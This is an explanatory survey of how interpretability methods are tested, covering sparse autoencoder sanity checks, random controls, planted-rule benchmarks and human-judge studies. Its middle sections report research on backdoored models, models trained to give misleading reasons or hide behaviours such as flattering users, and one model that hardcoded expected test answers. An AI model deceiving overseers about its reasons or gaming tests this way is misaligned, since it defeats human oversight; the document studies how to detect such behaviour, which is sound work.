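The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Newer designs limit the active latents directly. TopK keeps a fixed number for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input reasonably well on its own.

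The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. The hope is that rebuilding the activations from as few directions as possible at a time will recover the directions the network uses.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if its latents don't match the directions the network uses. Suppose a network represents work experience along (0.71, 0.71), but the dictionary contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations (3, 3) perfectly by giving both latents the value 3, although neither direction stands for experience. The sparsity penalty is supposed to favor the correct direction, which would need a single latent of about 4.2 instead of two that add up to 6. But a design that only limits the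 number of active latents doesn't penalize using two instead of one, as long as the total stays within the limit.

### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders learn the right directions by generating artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions, or features, in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation vector. The autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

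They measured the reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of x̂) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. For recovery, they compared each true feature with the most similar direction in the learned dictionary.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were far more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%.

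Recovering 7–9% of the features is less bad than it sounds, because the autoencoders mainly found the most common ones. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active. An autoencoder that misses the rest can still describe much of what happens in a typical input, but it would be poor at finding rare concepts. Differences in frequency also can't explain the poor result when all features were equally common.

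How well each design does also depends on the set-up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a larger artificial test with 16,384 features, some of which occur together or form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog". No design they tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka did best, despite its poor reconstructions. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own autoencoders on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last of four and TopK first. The two teams compared different sets of designs and trained them differently, so neither ranking is a safe guide to which design to use on a language model.

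### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used random controls instead. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change. Only the encoder and the constant b can learn.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. The thresholds and the dictionary can still learn.
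- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

Besides explained variance, they used three common metrics. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini describe a latent based on the texts that activate it most. A second copy of the model then received the description and 100 other texts, half of which activate the latent, and was scored on how accurately it predicted which ones do.

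Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents can identify a concept such as a person's profession. The tester picks the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on those latents. A classifier that guessed at random would score 0.5.

Causal editing uses a benchmark called RAVEL. For example, the tester replaces some of the latents for a sentence about Paris with those for Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended fact and for leaving other facts unchanged.

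In the paper's main comparison, the controls scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives more detailed results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
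|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single control matches the trained autoencoder on both probing and editing. The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder, whose editing score is far lower, and the 0.73 on editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probing. Across both models and all the controls, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

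The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a great deal, because each of its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was perpendicular to it. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a concept among all 73,728 purely random directions would typically be about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of coming within reach of a given concept's direction, but they can still get much closer to it than random directions would. The decoder's success on editing therefore doesn't show that random directions would do as well. The frozen decoder is the stricter test, and it scored only 0.55.

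A score of 0.55 is only slightly better than making no edit, which would score 0.5. Making no edit would fail completely on the intended fact and succeed completely on the others. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The controls match the trained autoencoders there because none of them does much better than making no edit.

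Changing a model's behaviour with a direction is not enough to show that the direction stands for one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other vectors each steered the model towards its own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one.

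### Faulty autoencoders or faulty metrics

When a control scores as well as a trained autoencoder, either training added little or the metric can't detect what it added. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the metrics, not of autoencoders in general.

Chanin's (2026) audit of the metrics, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports that reading. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. For single-latent probing, a difference between two single scores was reliable only if it was at least 0.035, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Averaging over seeds lowers that threshold, but the scores of Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoders also varied across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.026.

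Chanin also scored autoencoders throughout training. At some settings, two metrics in the same benchmark suite gave worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Different metrics ranked four similar autoencoders in almost unrelated orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five, though it also did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

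Explained variance distinguished the trained autoencoders from the controls in all 30 comparisons, but the tests on artificial data found that it can be high even when the directions are wrong. Probing and editing are closer to what users care about, but they distinguish trained autoencoders from random controls less reliably. The results with frozen controls are therefore mainly evidence against the metrics, while the evidence against the autoencoders comes from the artificial data, where the correct directions were known.

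An engineer who finds a latent described as "work experience" in a hiring model should therefore not rely on a high interpretability score. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen versions on the same data and reporting the gap on each metric, over several seeds if possible. Changing the work experience in real CVs would still test more directly whether the latent matches its description.

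### Randomising the language model

Another control trains the autoencoder as usual but randomises the language model it analyses. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used trained models, models saved before any training, and models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers.

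In many settings, the latents from random models were about as easy to describe as those from trained ones. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so the same word never had the same input twice, and interpretability fell almost to chance.

This last result suggests an explanation. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent that responds to "bank", and a language model can easily describe it. The description is accurate, but it is about the text, not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different words activated each latent. Latents became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few words in random models.

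So the metric failed to detect a real difference. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* reported that other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but attributed them partly to the software that writes and scores the descriptions. Heap and colleagues also point to earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. In chess, researchers can check a latent against definite facts, such as which piece stands on a square.

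### Whether neurons need untangling

Autoencoders became popular because single neurons, the individual units in a multilayer perceptron layer, seemed to respond to unrelated things. If most neurons have one clear function, researchers could study them directly, without asking whether an autoencoder's learned dictionary is better than a random one.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued for this view. It estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. The essay describes its audits as preliminary and says the figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the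 essay little more than a hunch.

In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) provided more systematic evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, activates for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but promotes the word "John" in both cases.

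This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add one concept in one text and a different concept in another. Three months earlier, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also from Anthropic, had described neurons as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context, and both descriptions could be correct.

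Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the neurons of a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to tell apart from a neuron's own topic than text on a closely related one. Heap and colleagues showed that a unit can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned, so neuron descriptions need random controls as much as autoencoders do. Tigges and colleagues include random directions among their baselines.

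The sparsity result may not extend to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron might be readable while the whole calculation is still too large for a person to follow. The study didn't test the claim that 90% have one job.

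Even if neurons were clear, autoencoders would still be needed in some parts of a model. Korznikov's and Heap's teams trained theirs on the residual stream, the activations that every layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression is much more necessary in the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as autoencoders do.

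### Random controls for influence scores

The same reasoning applies to influence scores. Deleting any 500 past applications leaves a classifier with less to learn from, so its output may change no matter which ones the employer deletes. The effect of deleting the 500 highest-scoring applications means little unless it is compared with the effect of deleting 500 random ones.

Without this comparison to random controls, both TrackStar's passages in Berdoz and colleagues' test and the "helpful" examples that Luo and colleagues deleted in their safety experiment would have seemed influential.

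The random set should resemble the chosen one in everything except its scores. If the 500 highest-scoring applications are all rejections, a fair control deletes 500 random rejections, because deleting any 500 rejections would probably make the classifier more lenient. One random set isn't enough, because its effect varies by chance. If the scores carried no information, the chosen set would have a larger effect than all of 19 random sets only one time in 20.

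Shuffling the scores takes less compute, because it can reuse models that are already retrained. In the earlier example with four past applications, the scores 4, 1, 0 and −2 gave a linear datamodeling score of 0.89. Of the 24 ways to assign those four scores to the applications, three, including the original, give 0.89 or more. A random assignment would therefore do at least as well one time in eight, so the 0.89 is weak evidence for the original scores. With hundreds of examples and subsets, shuffled scores would almost never come close to 0.89.

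Engineers can also shuffle the scores in ways that test narrower claims. They can exchange scores only between applications with the same verdict, to see whether the ranking contains more information than the verdicts alone. Or they can replace the marketing applicant's scores with those calculated for someone else. If the replacements predict the effects on her result just as well, the method has found applications that affect everyone's results and hasn't explained her rejection in particular.

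Finally, they can calculate the scores from an untrained network, as in the saliency-map test. Texts that share words can have similar gradients even before training, so gradient similarity might still retrieve sentences that look relevant. If the top-ten precision stayed the same, it would reflect word overlap instead of learning. Passing all these controls shows only that a method's scores contain some information about the model's training.

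## Testing explanations on models with a planted rule

Researchers test whether an explanation is right by training a rule they chose into a model, hiding the rule from a tester, and seeing whether an explanation method helps the tester recover it. This test is useful because an explanation can pass a random control and still be wrong. For example, an employer could train a copy of the hiring classifier to reject everyone without a certificate, then give it to an engineer who doesn't know the rule. An explanation that attributed the rejections to work experience would be wrong.

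### Planted triggers

The early versions of this test used backdoors, hidden behaviors in which a trigger in the input produces a wrong answer. *What Do You See?* (2020) planted triggers in 36 image classifiers and measured how much the areas highlighted by seven explanation methods overlapped with the trigger.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers that people could recognise in an image classifier. A smiley-face sticker made the classifier label a photo "bullfrog", and a fork anywhere in the photo could make it choose "cicada". They tested 16 saliency methods on photos that already contained a trigger, and most struggled to highlight it better than a simple edge detector.

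They also tested nine methods that generate images to make the model give a chosen answer, which don't require a photo with the trigger. A thousand people looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. No single method led people to the right option more than half the time, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) added four secret triggers, so entrants couldn't tune a method to a known answer. Its organisers describe this kind of test as "a basic sanity check".

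### Planted training examples

A backdoor can also be used to test influence functions, because the researchers know which training examples contain the trigger. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) put a small pattern on 50 training photos in each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and gave those photos the wrong label. When the pattern caused the model to misclassify a test photo, the paper's method retrieved nearly all the training photos responsible, while influence-based methods did much worse.

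Low recall in this test doesn't prove that the influence scores are wrong, because deleting one of 50 photos that teach the same rule may barely change the model.

The result also depends on which quantity the tester uses as the query. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted backdoors in language models and scored methods by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when the planted examples rank near the top. In one of its tests, gradient similarity scored 0.296 when the query was the margin in favor of the model's answer, but only 0.095 when the query was the loss on the model's whole response, no better than random ranking at 0.105.

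*Daunce* (2025) retrieved planted backdoor examples for two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, without access to the models' parameters. In randomly sampled cases, the top results for queries containing the trigger word consistently included planted examples. But the planted examples all share this unusual word, so a word search might have found them too.

### Programs compiled into a model

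Training a model on a rule determines its behavior but not the steps it uses to produce that behavior. A compiler called *Tracr* (2023) determines both by translating a short, readable program directly into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers then know every step of the calculation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers have used such models to check methods that search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task.

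Compiled models have the disadvantage of looking unlike trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they often have more layers than they need and much larger internal representations than usual. It also describes a later collection of 86 compiled models meant to be more realistic. Because a compiled model has a definite answer, we can tell when a method fails on it, but a method that succeeds may be relying on a tidiness that training doesn't produce.

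### Why a tool must beat asking

Suppose an engineer with an interpretability tool correctly identifies a planted hiring rule. The tool may deserve no credit if the engineer could have asked the model why it rejected someone and received an honest answer. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and designed the benchmark Pando to control for it. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, divided equally among three conditions:

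- **Faithful:** the model learns to give its decision followed by the true reason.
- **No explanation:** the model learns to give only the decision.
- **Misleading:** the model learns to give its decision followed by a reason from a different rule, which uses none of the same fields.

They also prove a limit on what a tool can add:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I/2)

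The quantity I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's next answer, beyond what the tester knows from earlier answers, the model's explanation and the new input. If the model has fully explained its rule, I is zero and no tool can help. Raising the tester's prediction accuracy by five percentage points requires an I of at least 0.005 nats. For comparison, the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats.

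### How Pando works

Each model makes a yes-or-no decision about a car purchase, a film or a possible policy violation. The input has ten fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. For a car, the fields include condition, colour, price and year.

The planted rule is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question. A tree of depth 1 might say yes to every used car. One of depth 2 might say yes to used cars under $50,000 and new cars over $55,000. Zhong and colleagues drew a new tree for every model, with a depth of one to four, and kept only models that followed their rule at least 95% of the time. The test has four steps:

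1. The tester receives ten random inputs with the model's decisions.
2. The tester also receives the output of one tool for those ten inputs.
3. The language model GPT-5.1 acts as the tester and writes down the rule it infers.
4. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of the model's decisions that it predicts correctly.

Asking the model also counts as a tool. The researchers start the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue.

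Two of the other tools use gradients. The simpler one measures how sensitive the decision is to the words in each field, and relevance patching (RelP) uses a modified gradient calculation for the same purpose. The logit lens shows which words a layer's activations would predict if that layer were the last. Circuit tracing draws a graph of how internal features affect each other and the output. The sparse autoencoder tool lists latents with their written descriptions, so it is the closest of the group to a concept-based attribution.

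### What the tools added

The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| Information given to the tester | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the model | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
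| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree search (no language model) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves faithfully, no tool did better than asking the model. In the other two conditions, the gradient-based tools raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points compared with using the ten decisions alone. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way, so some overlap. But every tool was tested on the same models and queries, so the comparison is more precise than the intervals suggest.

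RelP helped most when information was scarce. With three decisions instead of ten, its lead over the decisions alone was about 10 points when the models gave no explanation or a misleading one. RelP was also better at identifying which fields mattered than at predicting decisions. A tester who knows that price matters can still get the threshold wrong. Zhong and colleagues measured field identification with the F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. When the models gave no explanation, RelP scored 78.4% and the decisions alone scored 61.6%.

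The gains look smaller next to tree search, in the last row of the table. Tree search generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten decisions, and takes a vote among the rest. It uses nothing from inside the model, yet it did about as well as the plain gradient and almost matched RelP on the misleading models. So GPT-5.1 wasn't making full use of the ten decisions, and part of a tool's apparent benefit was available without it. However, tree search has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a tree, and RelP was still clearly better at identifying the fields, with an F1 score of 78.4% against 68.0%.

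### What the input contains and what the decision depends on

Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' outputs directly, without a language model to interpret them. For 80 car models that gave no explanations, they gave each of the five two-valued fields a score on every query. The logit lens score, for example, was how strongly the activations predicted the field's name. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from each of three sources:

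| Tool | Which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 2% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0% | 2% |
| Autoencoder latents, ranked by distinctiveness | 33% | 2% | 0% |
| Autoencoder latents, ranked by gradient | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns show what the input contains, and the last shows what the decision depends on. Like a probe, the logit lens can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Its score for "condition" mostly reflects that the field is "condition", and is about the same whether or not the model uses that field.

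One model's planted rule was to answer yes for used cars. Its highly active autoencoder latents had descriptions such as "references to the BMW brand and its products". A few descriptions mentioned condition, but nothing in the list showed that those were the ones that mattered. RelP gave condition the highest score, 7.85, but gave price 6.82 although the rule didn't use it. Price averages 7.3 even in models that don't use it, compared with 2.5 for condition, so a score means little without the field's usual level. The table leaves out price and the other number fields, so it may understate how much RelP's scores depend on the field.

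The autoencoder result is also limited because its scores count only latents whose written descriptions mention a field. They would miss a latent that tracked the rule but had a vague description. The test is fair to someone who relies on the descriptions, but it doesn't show that the latents themselves lack the information.

### A language model as the user

A tool could also fail because GPT-5.1, which interpreted the outputs, didn't understand the tool. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) also reports five attempts with the same RelP method on one depth-3 model. GPT-5.1 wrote a different rule almost every time, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averaging over 240 models reduces this noise, but a result for a single model is unreliable.

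Two results suggest that the tester's use of the tools wasn't the main obstacle in Pando. The direct analysis found almost no relevant signal in the tool outputs that failed to help. Zhong and colleagues also had the coding agent Claude Code spend about 25 hours improving how the tester used the tools. Claude Code tried 78 versions, including some with autoencoder latents, and ended only one to two points above RelP.

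*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat freely with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its behaviour. With chat alone, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a helper model writes varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. This tool uses only the model's output. Autoencoders and the logit lens, which use the model's internal activations, gave little benefit.

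Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces relevant evidence that the investigator fails to use. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. An autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, autoencoders raised the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8, but three other tools raised it to 14 or 15.

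AuditBench resembles an auditor's work more than Pando does, because the investigator has to work out what to look for. But Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench doesn't limit the number of questions or control what the model reveals about itself, so it can't isolate what a tool contributes.

### Easier or stranger than learned rules

Zhong and colleagues argue that Pando's simplicity makes its negative results more worrying, because a tool that fails on short rules with named fields is unlikely to succeed on a real model. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that models tend to learn triggers unusually strongly, so triggers may be much easier to find than ordinary faults.

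That argument assumes that planted rules are easier in every respect, but training a model to follow them may also make it behave abnormally. Wang and colleagues found that 80 of the released Pando models had lost about 14% of the original model's score for chat quality. On mathematics problems, a judge could tell their reasoning from the original model's about 77% of the time. Retraining the models on the same rules with a gentler method lowered that figure to between 53% and 58%. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general knowledge and chat quality, so its poor result in Pando may partly reflect damage from training. This is only a correlation, and in the team's own models with planted medical biases, similar correlations had opposite signs for race and gender.

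*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that the success of a detection tool can depend on how the rule was planted. The researchers used seven training methods to produce 61 small models, each with one of three quirks, such as favouring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41% of the time. When fresh models learned the quirks from the first models' answers, the success rate fell to 16%. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one quirk to another. A benchmark that plants every rule in the same way may therefore measure how well a tool detects that kind of training.

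Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to ordinary ones either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in unaltered models. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A language model then predicted whether such an edit would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a system that describes activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours.

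Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because a planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something absent from the conversation, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, so the tool has to show that the model relied on it. The verbal descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. This fits Pando's finding that most tools report what the input contains. Karvonen and colleagues tested no gradient-based tools, so it is still unknown whether RelP's advantage extends to ordinary behaviour.

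## Testing explanations with human judges

In Pando and AuditBench, a language model used the explanations to work out what another model was doing. Engineers and recruiters use explanations too, so researchers also test them on people. They can test whether a recruiter finds an explanation of the marketing applicant's rejection convincing, whether it helps the recruiter predict the classifier's other verdicts, or whether it helps recruiters make better decisions. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

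### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Human judges' opinions are the easiest evidence to collect. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to try an interface that shows several explanations of a model side by side. The specialists said it was useful for avoiding over-trust in predictions, but their opinions don't show that the interface would make them trust a wrong prediction any less.

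*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of trust in 19 experiments with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photo of a bird with an explanation of the model's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The explanation came from Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contributed most. Participants accepted 72% of the right answers, but also 67% of the wrong ones. The experiment had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much of this trust the explanations created.

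In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded on 71% of the birds the model had classified correctly and 26% of those it had misclassified, the latter being about the same as guessing.

### Predicting what a model will do

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations make models more simulatable. In forward simulation, people study some examples and then predict the model's output on other inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with the model's output and then predict the model's output on an edited version of that input.

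When people are tested on whether explanations help them predict a model's output, they must predict cases whose explanations they haven't seen, because some explanations reveal the model's answer. The test also needs a baseline score without explanations, because anyone can learn something about a model from examples of its output. The model should be wrong on half of the test cases. If a classifier is right about 90% of CVs, a recruiter who judged every applicant correctly could predict 90% of its decisions without using the explanations. For the same reason, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counts a prediction about a bird as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

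Hase and Bansal used all these controls with 32 students, who made 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes.

Only two of the five explanation methods clearly improved the judges' accuracy. LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points. Explanations that showed a similar training example raised accuracy by 10 points in counterfactual simulation. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points. The researchers made 20 comparisons, so they could expect about one significant result by chance.

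The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. On the income data, an explanation that combined several methods got one of the highest ratings, 5.1, but raised the students' accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. For reviews, Hase and Bansal estimate that a one-point increase in rating changes the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings may therefore not indicate whether an explanation helps.

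### The same explanation on different tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test on images, with 1,150 people. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, predicted its answers on seven new ones, and repeated this twice. The researchers measured

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

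and combined the results of the three rounds. A utility above 1 means that the explanations helped. As a further control, one group saw highlights that marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the model.

| Highlights | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
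| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky model relied on the background, such as snow, and Grad-CAM revealed this well. The plain gradient helped little with the huskies but tied for best on the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that highlights show where to look but not what to look for. People can't tell from a highlighted ear whether its width or its pointedness matters, which is a problem when the two animals have similar ears.

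They also compared usefulness with a common faithfulness score, which measures how much deleting the highlighted pixels lowers the model's output. Methods with better faithfulness scores were no more useful, and possibly less so. This is evidence against using the score to predict usefulness, but faithfulness itself may still matter, because deleting pixels creates unfamiliar images, which can distort the score.

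### Concepts against a grid of pictures

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared concept explanations with a very simple alternative. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks and trained a network to tell them apart. Because they could change one property at a time, they knew the network relied on the position of the legs, the animal's colour and the shape of the blocks. Background and posture had no consistent effect.

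Each participant used one kind of explanation to judge whether each of these five properties was relevant. One group saw the simple alternative, a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's confidence in its prediction. Another group saw pictures that changed gradually until the network's prediction changed. The concept group saw five concepts that an algorithm had found in the network's activations, each illustrated by pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

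The researchers kept the answers of 192 of the 240 participants. People answered correctly 81% of the time with the grid, 85% with the changing pictures and about 32% with the concepts. Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. In the concept group, 81% wrongly called the background relevant, compared with 4% of the grid group.

Participants' comments suggest that the concept explanations did poorly partly because the highlights often covered the whole animal, which can't show whether its colour or its shape matters. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's output, so the poor result may be due to these particular concepts and the way they were displayed. A well-chosen concept vector, or a plain statement such as "the model relies on colour", might do better. Still, the result shows that a concept method should have to beat a sorted list of the model's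 answers.

### Making better decisions

An employer may care more about hiring the right people than about predicting what the classifier will do. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. On average, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people working without help. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The type of explanation (feature scores, examples or counterfactuals) made no significant difference.

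*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested concept explanations with 705 people. A concept bottleneck model detects a few concepts in the input, then calculates its answer from those concepts alone. The displayed concepts are therefore the real basis of the answer, although the model may detect them wrongly.

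In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. The model looked for six concepts, such as time pressure and a request to reply, and was right about 80% of the time. People without help were right 76% of the time. Seeing the model's answer raised this to 81%, and seeing the concepts as well gave 83%, which was not significantly higher. Letting people change the concepts and watch the answer update also gave 83%. But the concepts did help when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

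The other experiment used photos of two sparrow species. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both experiments that concept explanations improve decisions only when people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts, and change them. The last condition is hard to interpret because people chose whether to change any concepts, and those who did may already have been more careful.

How much explanations help people depends on the task in other experiments too. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little that people couldn't already see. A recruiter might similarly gain nothing from learning that the classifier gives weight to work experience.

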